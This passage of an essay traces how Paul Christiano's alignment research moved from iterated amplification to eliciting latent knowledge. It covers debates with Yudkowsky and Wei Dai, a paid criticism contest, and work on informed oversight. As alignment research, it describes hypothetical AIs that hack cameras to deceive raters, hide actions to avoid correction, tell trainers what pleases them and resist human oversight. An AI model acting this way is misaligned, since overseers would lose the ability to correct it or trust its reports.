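In 2018 Christiano told Yudkowsky that he would give up on large-scale machine learning only once he was quite pessimistic about solving these problems. He never gave up on it, even after he returned to theory, which would be odd if private persuasion had been strong. The critique didn't convert other careful readers either. Shah summarised it in his newsletter and was most worried about whether a collection of agents could reach arbitrary capability and about what happens when imitation is imperfect.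 He had a weak intuition that many important tasks can't easily be decomposed, but was optimistic that experiments would settle the question. On this evidence, Yudkowsky's arguments were much better at showing where the plan was unfinished than at persuading people that it couldn't be finished.

### A disagreement that outlasted the change

In August 2019, well over a year after he began to think amplification needed fundamental additions, Christiano told AI Impacts that his debates with MIRI hadn't made much progress. MIRI's researchers would say that approaches like amplification only moved the core difficulty of alignment around without resolving it. Christiano wasn't convinced that such a core existed, and he asked what the belief was based on, since hardly any candidate solutions had been tried and failed. He was also skeptical of inferring from a few failed attempts that a problem is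 very hard, because in his experience such problems are often solved after ten years of work.

Christiano and MIRI also had different intuitions about evolution. MIRI often used it as a warning, because natural selection optimized for reproduction and produced humans, who want other things. Christiano imagined breeding an animal slightly smarter than a human and selecting it for docility, and thought this might work. As he understood MIRI's answer, no one could breed a creature that would stay friendly through radical increases in intelligence. He didn't see why that would be necessary if the first creature could help breed a slightly smarter friendly one. This inductive argument also underlies iterated amplification, and he still found it plausible in 2019.

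He thought that MIRI, for its part, had "given a lot of ground" over four years on outer alignment, the problem of having a correct test of whether an AI did the right thing. On inner alignment, where the worry is an AI that only appears to be doing the right thing, he remained optimistic about verification, interpretability and adversarial training, while MIRI remained very pessimistic. He said MIRI's researchers hadn't engaged with even the clearest statement of his hope from two years earlier, and partly blamed himself for not having stated it better. His account should be discounted somewhat because he was describing the other side of a disagreement, but it is consistent with Yudkowsky's warning in 2018 that he might have misunderstood the plan.

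Yudkowsky and Christiano were still arguing in March 2021, two months after Christiano left OpenAI. Christiano had written in *My research methodology* that an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction was an extreme and somewhat strange failure that should be avoidable. Yudkowsky found this bizarre. He said they both agreed that optimizing hard for almost anything leads to that outcome by default, and nobody could yet write concrete code to prevent it. He feared that newcomers would find Christiano's moderate tone reassuring. Christiano changed the wording because two readers had found it misleading, but said he still felt fine about what he had written. He compared the failure to a malicious file that, when unzipped, makes the computer record every keystroke and send it to a stranger. He said this may well happen without precautions, but people feel they ought to be able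 to write software that rules it out.

In his reply he also estimated how much of their disagreement concerned methods like his own. His greater optimism about new alignment technology might remove 25–50% of the total risk, and he called this the most interesting part of the dispute because both of them worked on it. A larger part of the disagreement came from his expectation that people could improvise until early AI systems had completely changed the situation. So even if Yudkowsky had persuaded him that amplification was hopeless, most of the gap between their forecasts would have remained.

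This continued disagreement is evidence against the idea that MIRI won Christiano over, though he could have accepted a particular objection while rejecting the pessimism that came with it. In June 2022 he published *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, partly in response to Yudkowsky's long list of reasons to expect catastrophe. He began with the points they agreed on, including a good chance that powerful AI systems will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity. *Critical review of Christiano’s disagreements with Yudkowsky*, written for LessWrong's review of that year's posts, treats the two men as representing opposite camps in a continuing debate, with most safety researchers in industry on Christiano's side.

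## Did Wei Dai's objections and a paid contest for criticism change the plan?

Wei Dai's objections match Christiano's later reasons better than Yudkowsky's do. Dai is an independent researcher, known outside the field for an early proposal for digital cash. He worried mainly about knowledge that people have but can't put into words. In amplification, people split tasks into small pieces, and much of what they know may be useless once the pieces are small enough.

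### Translation in small pieces

Dai's usual example was translation. Someone fluent in English and French learned both languages from years of hearing and reading them, and can't recite most of what they know. They can use that knowledge only by taking in a sentence with its context and noticing what it means. If they see only one word, or a question about the grammar of half a clause, they can't use most of their skill.

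Adding more people doesn't obviously help. As Shah remembered the objection, the workers know only one of the two languages, so none of them can translate to begin with. They could study a large collection of translated sentences together, but then they would be doing by hand what a neural network does when it trains. Dai thought that even an expert translator might end up doing this. The only way he knew for amplification to match the best machine translator was for the person to act as a "human transistor", carrying out the machine's calculations and ignoring what the words meant.

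The obvious remedy is to let the person read the whole sentence, but Christiano wanted small pieces for security. Even a well-meaning overseer might behave badly after reading some rare or malicious input. He hoped that a team whose members saw only short, safe messages would be harder to corrupt than any one of them, and called this "security amplification". In an essay on the idea, he accepted that the team would lose some abilities, because its "impoverished overseer" could respond only to the billion most common queries.

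Dai concluded that amplification could be aligned or could perform as well as the best systems, "but not both at the same time". If the pieces are small, the system may be safe but will translate worse than a rival trained on whole sentences. If they are large, it keeps the skill but lets in the inputs that the splitting was supposed to keep out.

Christiano thought people could split up translation after all. Some workers would turn the source text into a representation of its meaning, and others would turn that representation into the target language. To find a sentence's meaning, a worker would cut it in two at every possible place. Other workers would list the plausible meanings of each half, and a third group would judge how plausible each combination was, perhaps by searching a database for similar phrases. Christiano had often played a game in which someone named a task that seemed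 hard to split and he tried to split it, and he found it very hard to get stuck.

Dai tested this with a subtly ambiguous sentence about undisciplined children who couldn't sit still. Christiano's sketch produced one reading, but he wasn't sure the workers could find the other without "a very large database search" or a deliberate search through similar meanings. The test was inconclusive because neither could write out the full tree of questions, which would have been exponentially large.

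Dai also pointed out that the workers would need to know linguistics well, which may be harder for a machine to learn than translation. At the time, systems could learn translation from pairs of sentences but could not learn linguistics. Christiano agreed that this restricts amplification in general, because each intermediate skill has to be learnable too.

Another difficulty was correcting mistakes. When a neural network mistranslates a sentence, training automatically works out how much each connection contributed and adjusts it. In a huge tree of questions and answers, it is much less clear what to change. William Saunders, another participant in these discussions, suggested working back from the correct translation and asking at each step how the answers below should have been different. This would take about as much work as producing the translation. Dai replied that the trees were exponentially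 large and that distillation had already compressed them into a model, so he didn't know how to think about it. The obstacle Christiano described in 2021, unwieldy intermediate results, is closer to this difficulty than to the original objection. But Dai discussed the problem of correcting mistakes mainly with Saunders, and Christiano didn't mention it in his account of why he changed his mind.

### What did the plan have to compete with?

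Christiano's main answer to the dilemma was that learning from human translators lay outside his scope. He wanted to compete with model-free reinforcement learning and the kind of search and learning used by AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo. He compared translators, as a useful but possibly harmful source of data, to a message from aliens that might contain a powerful AI design. If such data were dangerous to use, people would have to agree not to use it, and a better training method wouldn't remove the danger. He considered a problem out of scope if it would still occur with a secure, well-meaning human in the AI's place.

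Dai asked whether this was "cheating", since a rival could get better performance just by running Christiano's own method with larger pieces. He also noted that people had understood the plan to be more ambitious. Ajeya Cotra, who later co-authored the report on eliciting latent knowledge, wrote in a summary that the hope was to keep a system aligned while matching state-of-the-art performance. Christiano agreed he should state the goal more carefully, but he didn't think the excluded problem was particularly important.

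Dai raised the problem again, using the example of creative insight, when a solution comes to someone after years of thinking. People can't describe how they search for such ideas, so they can't divide the search among workers. But a reinforcement learner might eventually acquire similar search habits by trial and error, and amplification would then have to match that learner.

Christiano replied that amplification could learn them in the same way. Saunders explained how this might work for a search through a series of yes-or-no choices, where ten choices give 1,024 combinations and twenty give more than a million. The system can search the short problems exhaustively, train a model to recognise branches that aren't worth exploring, and use that model to prune the longer search, all without anyone having to introspect. Christiano said the difficult part was doing this without introducing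 harmful optimization.

This is a good answer to the argument from creative insight, but it doesn't help with translation, where the knowledge comes from data rather than search. Leaving such knowledge out of scope made the plan easier to defend but less useful. Christiano had focused on reinforcement learning partly because he thought it the most likely form of powerful AI in the short term. Language models, which learn from huge amounts of human writing, later became central to the field and to his job at OpenAI. This shift may have made Dai's objection harder to set aside, although Christiano doesn't give it as a reason for changing his mind.

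### From a workshop in 2016 to inaccessible information

In 2021 Dai recalled writing about translation and amplification in a 2016 comment thread. Christiano first remembered discussing the example at a workshop, which he also thought was in 2016. He may not have thought of the thread and the workshop as separate events. In a later exchange, Christiano reminded Dai that they had talked about how to split up translation at a MIRI workshop. Dai answered that he hadn't understood the discussion well enough to remember it.

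If Christiano had this workshop in mind, then Dai, one of his most persistent critics, was there the first time Christiano remembers considering the problem. That doesn't show that Dai brought it up, and the two recollections don't establish whether the workshop or the comment thread came first.

There is better evidence that Dai influenced the plan before the contest. In 2018, Christiano told a commenter, apparently Dai, that an earlier comment had "forced me to lower my overall goals." Christiano's willingness to accept an impoverished overseer looks like one such lowered goal. Dai apparently persuaded him to expect less of amplification, but not to look for something else.

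Shah thought the 2020 essay on inaccessible information restated the translation objection. An example in his draft summary of Christiano's research method helps to test this. In his example, a system learns a language from a large amount of text and then seeks power whenever it works in that language. The amplified overseer may be unable to detect this.

In both Shah's example and Dai's, a person or a model has learned something from a large amount of data that people can't reconstruct through short steps. In Dai's example, a person has the knowledge but loses access to it when the task is split up. The translation is then likely to be bad, and splitting the task into larger pieces would help. In Shah's example, only the model has learned the language, and it may translate perfectly while doing something harmful. Larger pieces wouldn't help there, because the overseer never knew the language.

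So Shah was right that the difficulty has the same source, but the later argument adds a reason to think it is dangerous. Dai doubted that his objection and the later argument were closely connected, and his doubt deserves some weight because a close connection would have given him more credit. Someone who started from his objection would still have had to ask what a model might do with knowledge its overseer lacked. Christiano says he worked this out from his own examples.

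### Ten thousand dollars for a fatal flaw

Christiano's approach drew little written criticism for a long time. Dai worried that it looked more promising than MIRI's only because it had received less scrutiny, and guessed that people had discussed MIRI's approach online at least ten times as much. He noted that several people, including some at MIRI, had apparently looked into Christiano's ideas without writing down their criticisms.

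In March 2018, Christiano ran a contest offering at least $10,000, to be shared among one to three winners, for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. Anyone could enter by posting a link in the comments by 20 April, and work that was already public also qualified. He would choose the winners himself or delegate the choice, and he did not promise that his decisions would be defensible.

Christiano already knew of many possible problems, so rather than a longer list, he most wanted entries that took one problem, considered the plausible ways around it, and showed that they systematically failed. The argument didn't have to be a formal proof. It could rest on strange situations, since he hoped for a method that would work even under very pessimistic assumptions. He warned that the contest wasn't meant to be fair, because he hadn't explained his ideas clearly and they might be completely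 wrong but still hard to refute.

Dai won $5,000 for a post on corrigibility and the discussion around it. Christiano's plan relied on people having a sense of what it means to be helpful and keep the user in control, and on amplification preserving that sense. Dai argued that people may know this the way they know a language. To be corrigible himself, he found, he would form a picture of the user from everything he knew, including about people in general. He would use that picture to interpret the request, then balance the request against the user's values and, above all, the user's control. Much of this relies on judgment that he couldn't spell out. A worker who sees only a fragment of the task can't exercise that judgment, and may not even notice that a request is ambiguous. A team of such workers would be too literal and lack common sense.

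Dai also considered a solution that Christiano had proposed for translation, in which the amplified system learns the missing knowledge from outside sources, such as books, videos and questions to people. But if the workers contributed little except literal-minded labour, Dai didn't see why they should do the learning instead of ordinary machine learning. Consulting people also brought back the original dilemma. A system that learns from them through rich interactions may corrupt them and then learn the corrupted version, while one that asks only small questions won't get all the information. He concluded that he could see no safe way for an AI to learn corrigibility.

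This is the kind of argument Christiano had requested, because Dai followed the problem through an attempted solution. But Dai was partly objecting to a stronger requirement than Christiano had intended. He imagined asking an AI to make money for him and finding that it had secretly hacked a bank because it didn't know that this was against his morals. Christiano considered this a failure of competence. He would call the AI incorrigible if it hid the hack to stop its user from correcting it. He hoped that an AI could reliably avoid such behaviour even with an imperfect understanding of its user, and that people could then fix its other mistakes. Dai later noted in his post that he had used "corrigibility" somewhat differently from Christiano.

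The discussion still exposed a gap, because Christiano admitted that he didn't know exactly what an overseer should do to be corrigible. In one of his own examples, workers first asked what the user wanted and then asked what behaviour was best according to those values. He now called the second question "obviously broken", because the best behaviour by those values might include stopping a meddlesome human from interfering, and because workers would have no reason to check whether their guess about the values was right. He suggested that workers instead ask what they should do given their best guess. He thought it looked feasible to carry this attitude through a whole computation, but he wasn't sure.

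Eric Langlois received $3,000 for arguing that security amplification was harder than it looked. He criticized meta-execution, a form of amplification in which workers pass one another short messages that can point to further messages. Langlois thought such a system could carry out any computation an ordinary computer can. For example, one message could hold a computer's memory and another could record which part to read next. Each worker would see only harmless fragments, but the right input might make the team run a program chosen by an attacker.

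Langlois acknowledged that this was a property of the framework, which a particular team might not have. But systems often acquire such abilities without anyone intending it. In one known kind of software attack, an intruder strings together fragments of a program's existing code and can make the program do almost anything. With Saunders's help, Langlois added that smaller messages might even make matters worse, because workers who see less are less able to recognise an attack. This resembles Yudkowsky's worry about good people operating a machine they don't understand, except that here someone is also trying to misuse the machine. Christiano called the argument an "intuition pump", which seems right, since it gives a reason to expect trouble without showing that every defence would fail.

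He didn't reward Langlois's other argument, that if distillation could preserve a person's values, one might as well skip amplification and distil those values directly. A commenter objected that early models were supposed to learn corrigibility first and a user's values only later. Langlois replied that one could then distil corrigibility directly. The answer was that distillation was supposed to start with a powerful aligned system and make it faster, and amplification was supposed to produce that system.

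Saunders won the remaining $2,000 for explaining a constraint on the design that would make people less optimistic about it. His post distinguished high-bandwidth oversight, in which the person sees a large part of the problem at once, from low-bandwidth oversight, in which they see only small pieces. Low-bandwidth oversight protects better against harmful inputs but can't use much of what the person knows. Christiano classed the entry as a clarification rather than a new observation.

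### Did the winners change his mind?

The contest was a rough test of whether critics had a decisive argument they hadn't shared. If they had, an invitation and $10,000 should have drawn it out, and Christiano should then have changed his plan. He wrote afterwards that the process had helped with "clarifying my own thinking" and had shown him where he needed to communicate better. He didn't announce a change of plan, and that October he was still presenting amplification as his current approach.

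The awards are poor evidence that anyone persuaded him, because he had promised to pay out at least $10,000 and paid exactly that. He had also said that he probably wouldn't have time to engage much with entries, but would engage with any that significantly shifted his view. His long exchanges with Dai suggest that he took those objections seriously, though he may only have wanted to correct misunderstandings.

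The experiment was also weak because it lasted only a few weeks and Christiano was judging criticism of his own plan. He has said that by early 2018 he already thought amplification needed fundamental additions. If so, an entrant could have agreed with him completely without changing the plan.

One part of the plan, the work on security amplification and meta-execution, did fade away. Some years later, someone asked on LessWrong why people hardly ever discussed either idea any more, after a search turned up one passing reference in three years. They wondered whether researchers thought the problem unimportant or too hard, or had too many others to work on. All three awards concerned the difficulty of working in small, safe pieces, so the winning entries may have contributed to the decline. But Christiano doesn't appear to have said so, and his attention was moving to what an overseer could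 know about a model.

Dai made other criticisms that correspond even less to what Christiano did next. In a discussion with Shah, Dai argued that AI might speed up technology more than philosophy, because engineers, unlike philosophers, can check their ideas against experiments. A corrigible AI might then help people gain enormous power before they understood what they ought to want, and if their values became corrupted along the way, the AI probably wouldn't undo the damage. Shah expected AI systems to have roughly human strengths and weaknesses, and thought that philosophy might even have more room to improve, but he admitted that he had no good arguments for his optimism. If this criticism had redirected Christiano, he would probably have started working on how AI could help with philosophy. Dai objected to statements so favourable to corrigibility that they discouraged research on alternatives,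 but he wasn't asking people to give up on it.

Christiano also didn't adopt Dai's general outlook. In 2021 Dai asked why the history of cryptography, which had made him much more pessimistic about alignment, hadn't had the same effect on Christiano. Security proofs often rest on assumptions that turn out to be wrong. Christiano answered that theorists can usually describe the possible attacks in advance, and that the problem is mostly that people don't prioritize them. He acknowledged that he might become more pessimistic if he went through concrete cases where careful analyses had failed in surprising ways.

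### The best critic

During Christiano's public Q&A in April 2021, someone asked, "Who's the best critic of your alignment research?" and wanted to know what that critic had been right about. Christiano doesn't seem to have replied. He had only "vaguely" hoped to write something for each of the roughly 80 questions, and he apparently skipped others too, including one about the most common mistaken intuition among alignment researchers. So his silence is not much evidence that he thought his critics had been wrong or was unwilling to credit them.

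In another answer, Christiano named two candidates for the work he was most proud of: making it more practical to train AI systems from human feedback, and a line of theoretical work that ran from his early proposals through iterated amplification to a clear picture of its limits, and then to his current research. He presented the discovery of those limits as part of his own work. Asked for the most important thing the field had learned in ten years, apart from his own contributions, he chose the arguments about models that learn to pursue goals of their own. He didn't mention the argument about knowledge that people can't break into pieces.

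Yet Christiano was aware that he might receive too much credit. When someone asked him to imagine that his research had turned out to be harmful, he suggested, without naming anyone, that he might have claimed ideas that others would have developed further or better, or even ended up "stealing the credit".

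## Which problems had the authors already named themselves?

In the post that announced his contest for criticism in March 2018, Christiano listed six obstacles that he thought might kill his approach:

1. Some important parts of thinking may be too big to learn safely from a person and impossible to split up safely.
2. To notice when an AI is resisting correction, an amplified overseer may need a model of the world as good as the AI's own. Building one may mean solving the fundamental problems that interested MIRI, which amplification was supposed to get around.
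3. Amplification may magnify some errors, or some harmful optimization, in ways that are hard to control.
4. Corrigibility may be incoherent, too hard to learn, or less protective than he hoped, or amplification may not preserve it.
5. It may be impossible to guarantee safe behaviour in the worst case.
6. Informed oversight may be impossible even if amplification works well, especially when the overseer has to judge which actions would be catastrophic.

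He hoped for a solution that "knowably works under extremely pessimistic assumptions".

A list this broad would match many possible changes of direction, so the fact that it matches the one that happened proves little. Christiano's later work is better evidence. Over the next three years he published a series of proposals and reasons they could fail, nearly all about whether an overseer can know what a model knows.

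### Hacking the cameras

In 2018 Christiano described an "unaligned benchmark", a simple method for training a powerful AI. Any safe method would have to compete with it. One model learns from camera footage to predict what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions. People rate some of the predicted videos, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. The AI then searches for the actions with the highest predicted rating.

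This goes wrong if the first model understands the world better than the raters do. The AI might change some configuration files in a way that opens a security hole no person would recognise, and send an innocent-looking email that asks an outside attacker for help. Once it controls the cameras, it can show people a future that looks better than any real one, so the search prefers this plan to an honest one. Christiano thought something like this was pretty likely eventually, though perhaps not for a long time.

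People had already misjudged videos in a harmless setting. In 2017 Amodei and colleagues reported that people watching a simulated robot hand try to grasp a ball sometimes thought it was holding the ball when it was only in front of it, and so rewarded the wrong behaviour.

Amplification can remedy this only if the AI assistants know what the planning model knows. They could then point out consequences that a rater missed, and might notice the strange configuration file, for example. If the model has discovered a kind of security hole that none of the assistants understands, consulting more of them won't help. This is the problem of informed oversight, and in 2018 Christiano could not state exactly what a solution would require.

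### What must an overseer know?

Christiano attempted to formalize universality in January 2019, in *Towards formalizing universality*. Roughly, an overseer is universal if it is better informed than any computation simpler than itself. He believed that the safety of iterated amplification largely depended on whether HCH, the ideal tree of people consulting people, had this property.

The definition compares an overseer A, such as a debate or a tree of people, with a computation C, such as a trained network. We can find out what A believes by asking it, but C may not answer questions, so we have to infer its beliefs from its behaviour. For example, if a chess program makes a certain move, we can assume that it is trying to win and conclude that it believes a particular line of play favours black. Other interpretations of the program would give other beliefs. Christiano wanted A to be better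 informed than C on every reasonable interpretation.

"Better informed" can't mean closer to the truth on every question, since learning a true fact will almost certainly move some estimates in the wrong direction. Christiano instead asked whom an outside judge would trust. Write E[X] for the judge's best estimate of some quantity X, and E_A[X] for A's estimate. A dominates C, from the judge's point of view, if

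E[X | Φ] = E[E_A[X] | Φ]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about what A and C believe. Suppose the judge learns that A puts the chance of a hidden security hole at about 90% and C puts it at about 10%. If A dominates C, the judge should also say about 90%. C's disagreement is no reason to change that, because A has already taken into account everything useful that C knows.

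No fixed overseer can dominate every computation, because computations can be arbitrarily sophisticated. So Christiano let the overseer grow with the computation C that it oversees, but wanted it to be only slightly more powerful than C. A much more powerful overseer might be safe but need far too much compute to be competitive.

Universality would solve informed oversight. If an AI chooses one action over another because its overseer scores the first higher, the overseer must believe that the first action is better. Anyone who trusts the overseer's beliefs over the AI's and their own should believe it too. A plan to hack the cameras would get a low score, because the overseer would know whatever the AI knew about the hack.

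Knowledge that comes from a search is especially hard for an overseer to match. Suppose C tries a vast number of programs, finds one that labels a set of old images correctly, and runs it on a new image. The program's record is a good reason to trust it, even if no one understands how it works, so the overseer can't ignore it and has to work out what it implies about the new image.

Christiano considered several kinds of program that such a search might find. The easiest for an overseer is one that reasons from a few axioms, such as that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. The overseer can follow the deductions and check how well the axioms predict the known answers. By Bayes' theorem,

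P(axioms | answers) ∝ P(answers | axioms) × P(axioms),

so if the axioms predict well enough, the overseer comes to believe them and can draw the same conclusions as the program.

A program that simulates a room atom by atom is a harder case. The overseer can confirm the physics in the same way, but if Alice and Bob are in the room, the simulation also contains facts about them, which the overseer has to recover from the positions of atoms. Christiano suggested searching for "bridging" hypotheses that connect atoms to people, and believing the ones that explain additional facts. This is close to the problem he published almost three years later as eliciting latent knowledge.

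In 2021, Christiano recalled thinking by early 2018 that amplification needed fundamental additions. He had written in *Towards formalizing universality*, in January 2019, that none of the practical versions of amplification and debate he had listed was plausibly universal "without some additional mechanisms", even if the idealised versions were. This doesn't confirm the early 2018 date, but it shows, without relying on his memory, that he held the belief at least 18 months before he published a proposal for such a mechanism.

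### Facts that nobody can check

*Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020) then described the facts that an overseer might miss. It called a fact accessible if people can check it, or if a model that has learned to predict checkable facts would also get it right. For example, people can check a model's prediction of what Alice will say by waiting to see whether she says it. The model may predict well because it represents what she is thinking, but no one can check her thoughts directly, and a model that predicts her words won't automatically describe her thoughts. Similarly, checking who really controls a bank account is harder than checking what its statement shows.

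In *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, Alex Flint imagines a world that has machine learning but not Newton's mechanics. People there train a network on a few hundred days of observations, and it accurately predicts where the planets will appear many days later, but they still don't know the physics.

Christiano objected that rewarding a model for plausible, mutually consistent answers might not train it to report inaccessible facts, because two very different policies could earn that reward. Asked what Alice is thinking, a model could translate its picture of her mind into words, or it could work out which answer would most please its trainer. Pleasing the trainer may be simpler to learn, because the model can already predict people and only has to replace the question about Alice with one about the trainer, whereas translation needs new machinery. Once the model understands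 its training well enough, pleasing the trainer should also score at least as well as honesty, because the model can give whatever answer the checks reward.

He thought this would become dangerous if people cared about the inaccessible facts, systems that used them outcompeted systems that didn't, and some AI systems could use them to gain influence. To illustrate the competitive disadvantage, he imagined a company that made every decision by testing its effect on things that are easy to measure. Its code would become unmaintainable, and it would use up its customers' goodwill and get into trouble with regulators.

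Safe uses of AI also have a stricter requirement than dangerous ones. To make AI systems help people flourish, developers need access to how well things are really going. A dangerous AI only needs some accessible long-term goal that is easier to achieve with more influence. One such goal might be total reward over the next fifty years, if a model that can predict reward over fifty minutes can also predict it accurately over fifty years.

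Christiano later described a case in which amplification and debate would both fail. An AI is trained on many videos, and the training searches through possible models of physics until it finds a good one. That model can predict what cameras will show, and also events off screen, such as what code is running on someone's computer. But the search depends on intermediate results that the AI can neither memorise nor recompute, an obstacle Christiano also described to Shah. So there seems to be no way to split the search into pieces for assistants or debaters.

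If people refuse to use the model because they can't tell whether to trust it, they lose to competitors who do use it. But if they use it, the AI may find a plan in which computers out of view take over the cameras, and amplification can't reveal what those computers are doing.

Christiano concluded that amplification and debate probably weren't a scalable solution "on their own", but he also called iterated amplification "by far our best concrete alignment strategy to scale up". He didn't think any other approach did better on this problem, and he described MIRI's approach as despair plus the hope of finding some other way to build powerful AI. The previous year he had told AI Impacts that even if amplification wasn't the answer, it probably shared subproblems with whatever turned out to be important. He had found a serious obstacle but no better plan, which may be why he worked on the obstacle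 without announcing that he had given up on amplification.

### A repair that also failed

Imitative generalization, which he proposed the next month, was meant to get around the need to repeat the search in small pieces. Ordinary training considers all the models that a network can express and tries to find one that predicts well. Imitative generalization considers only models that a person can understand and use, perhaps with the help of AI assistants. In simplified form, it looks for the model z that maximises

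log P_H(z) + log P_H(data | z),

where P_H(z) is how plausible the person finds z, and P_H(data | z) is the probability that the person would give to the data after accepting z. Another network learns to imitate the person's predictions, so that the search can try many models without asking someone about each one. If this works, people end up with a model that predicts the videos and that they can also use to work out whether someone has hacked the cameras.

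By March 2021 Christiano had a story in which the simplest version of this fails. Suppose the best model describes the world as atoms, and the easiest way to predict a video is to read it directly from the simulated atoms of the computer that stores it. The model never needs to mention people or cameras. Adding an account of how atoms make up a person would make the model less plausible without improving any prediction. If it made the model a thousand times less plausible, for instance, the score would fall by log 1,000 with no gain to offset it. The search will therefore leave out that account, even though people need it.

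Christiano looked for flaws in this story and found one. A detailed simulation of physics can't include the computer running it, so no AI could work in exactly this way. But the AI could still use a model with concepts that were simpler than human ones, or just alien, and the same difficulty would arise. He decided that the failure could probably happen in reality and went back to improving or replacing imitative generalization.

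He acknowledged that this scenario was strange and said he had included it partly to show how far he was willing to stretch the word "plausible". He had moved from the proposal to a reason for doubting it in about eight months, through theoretical argument alone. Nobody had built a working system of this kind and watched it fail.

### What is left when everything else works

In their report on eliciting latent knowledge, Christiano and colleagues set aside every other objection to amplification, debate and imitative generalization, and looked for what would still go wrong. In their example, an AI operates the machinery of a vault that holds a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show. Another part, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases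 simple enough for them to know the answer.

To make the failure precise, they supposed that both the predictor and the human reason with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a set of variables together with the probabilities that link them. The predictor's network might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The human's might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". Training could produce either of two reporters:

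- **The direct translator** converts the predictor's variables into the human's. It goes through the points in space, finds the diamond and reports where it is.
- **The human simulator** takes only the predicted video and the planned actions, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

If a robber steals the diamond and fakes the video, the translator reports the theft, but the simulator answers that the diamond is safe. Both give the same answers in the training cases unless the people labeling those cases make a mistake, in which case the simulator scores better because it makes the same mistake.

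An obvious response is to collect better labels, for example by having a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the operator exploits a flaw in the camera's software, while an observer checks for other flaws and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer will get some training cases wrong. A reporter that imitates a more careful observer, who checks every flaw a person could think of, will get them right, but it will still miss an attack that depends on physics no person understands.

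AI assistants trained with amplification or debate might teach people the missing physics. Christiano and colleagues assumed that these methods would produce assistants that did science well and described their results honestly. Even so, for some kinds of knowledge, training a network may take far fewer resources than doing science. Building a system that explains why a protein folds as it does might take far more resources than building a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. If the assistants have to stay within a competitive budget, the predictor may contain knowledge that they can't teach anyone.

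Imitative generalization might close that gap by finding the best model the budget allows. But that model may have no variable for the diamond, or for anything else people care about. People would then have excellent predictions but no obvious way to label anything except the video. Christiano and colleagues called the remaining problem ontology identification, which means working out how the concepts in an unfamiliar model correspond to human ones.

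They also looked for ways to favour the translator when both reporters give the same answers. Penalising complicated reporters can fail, even though translating a few concepts seems simpler than simulating a person's whole way of thinking. The translator's complexity can grow with the predictor, while the simulator's depends on the human, so the simulator is simpler if the predictor is big enough. A penalty on computing time looked more promising, because the translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. They could still describe cases where this fails, but they thought a clever choice of training data might fix those cases.

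The authors were fairly optimistic about the problem as a whole. Some of their ideas seemed to handle the simplest version of the counterexample, and they were no longer sure there was a fundamental difficulty.

Christiano had spent time on other possible faults in amplification and debate, including the obfuscated arguments that he and Barnes had described. By December 2021 he thought the most severe difficulties would remain even if both methods worked. So he could move on from the methods without concluding that they were bad at what they were designed to do.

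### Why a strange case was enough

These stories mattered to Christiano because of his worst-case standard, which he set out in a March 2021 essay on his research methodology. He alternated between thinking of an algorithm and a story about how it fails. A story counted against an algorithm if it was consistent with everything he was prepared to assume about the world and ended in bad misalignment or an uncompetitive system.

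If every algorithm failed and he had no new ideas, he added detail to the failure stories to check whether they were possible. He could also try to combine the stories into a general argument that the problem had no solution, which he would have counted as a kind of success.

Christiano thought that looking for ways an algorithm could fail might be faster than studying how it behaves in practice, because it is often easier to think of one failure than to work out what usually happens. He could also use simple, extreme examples instead of messy real ones. An algorithm that survived this test would have a good chance of working even if nobody could predict what future AI would look like. In the ELK report, he and his colleagues added that they feared a less demanding method might work for human-level AI but break down soon afterwards, before anyone had time to develop another.

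Christiano put the chance of finding an algorithm with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. In the ELK report he gave perhaps a 50% chance that the problem could be solved in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. His optimism came partly from theoretical computer science, where he thought people surprisingly often either solve a problem or find out why they can't. But he called the basis for his estimate "a soup of optimistic intuitions", and thought there was maybe a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work would matter.

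After the ELK report came out, one critic argued that this way of working leads researchers to search "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". They reject a simple proposal because of one speculative danger, reject the next because of another, and end up with something very strange. The critic's example was an AI rewarded for approaching diamonds, which might learn to care about the reward process instead. But if the network first learned by predicting and imitating human data, it may not have a detailed model of its own training, and the early rewards may attach to its concept of a diamond. Researchers could test much of this, but a worst-case argument encourages them to drop the idea before testing it.

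A defender of the method replied that whoever proposes an algorithm can argue back, either by claiming that a failure is improbable or by running an experiment. The critic agreed that this would be productive and said the complaint was about how people tended to use the method. They still disagreed about how much experiments could show. The defender doubted that examining today's networks could reveal much about future ones.

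Christiano had already answered the similar complaint that real networks don't simulate atoms or reason by tidy deduction. He expected powerful models to do some things that resemble these simple cases, and he hadn't seen any alignment method that worked because a model was complicated. This is a good reason to study simple cases, but not to reject a method that fails in only a few of them.

The defender's reply doesn't fully protect Christiano's version of the method either, because his was stricter. In the ELK report, a training strategy fails if any possible predictor defeats it, "regardless of how likely that is". A researcher who wanted something that would probably work could therefore accept all of Christiano's counterexamples and keep working on debate, which makes Irving's decision to do so easier to understand.

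The standard doesn't fully explain the timing, though. Christiano was already hoping for a solution that would work under extremely pessimistic assumptions when he announced the contest in 2018, and he stayed at OpenAI for almost three more years.

### Were they really his own problems?

The series of proposals and failures explains the direction of the change very well because it leads to eliciting latent knowledge in particular, which Yudkowsky's objections about imitation and Dai's objections about small pieces do not. Christiano recorded most of the series in documents he published along the way, so this explanation doesn't depend much on his memory.

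But the series simplifies the history. In 2021, Christiano arranged human feedback, amplification and imitative generalization in that order to illustrate his method. He had been working on amplification since 2016, before he published the work on human feedback that it appears to improve on.

The ELK report also gives a slightly different account of how he got there. In this version, he started from a "more ominous" failure, in which training produces an AI that competently pursues goals of its own. He then looked for ways to learn what such an AI would know without building it, which led him to imitative generalization. Ontology identification was the most obvious remaining difficulty. Both accounts may be true, since a proposal can respond to more than one worry, but this one gives a larger role to the danger of AI systems with their own goals, which MIRI had emphasised for years.

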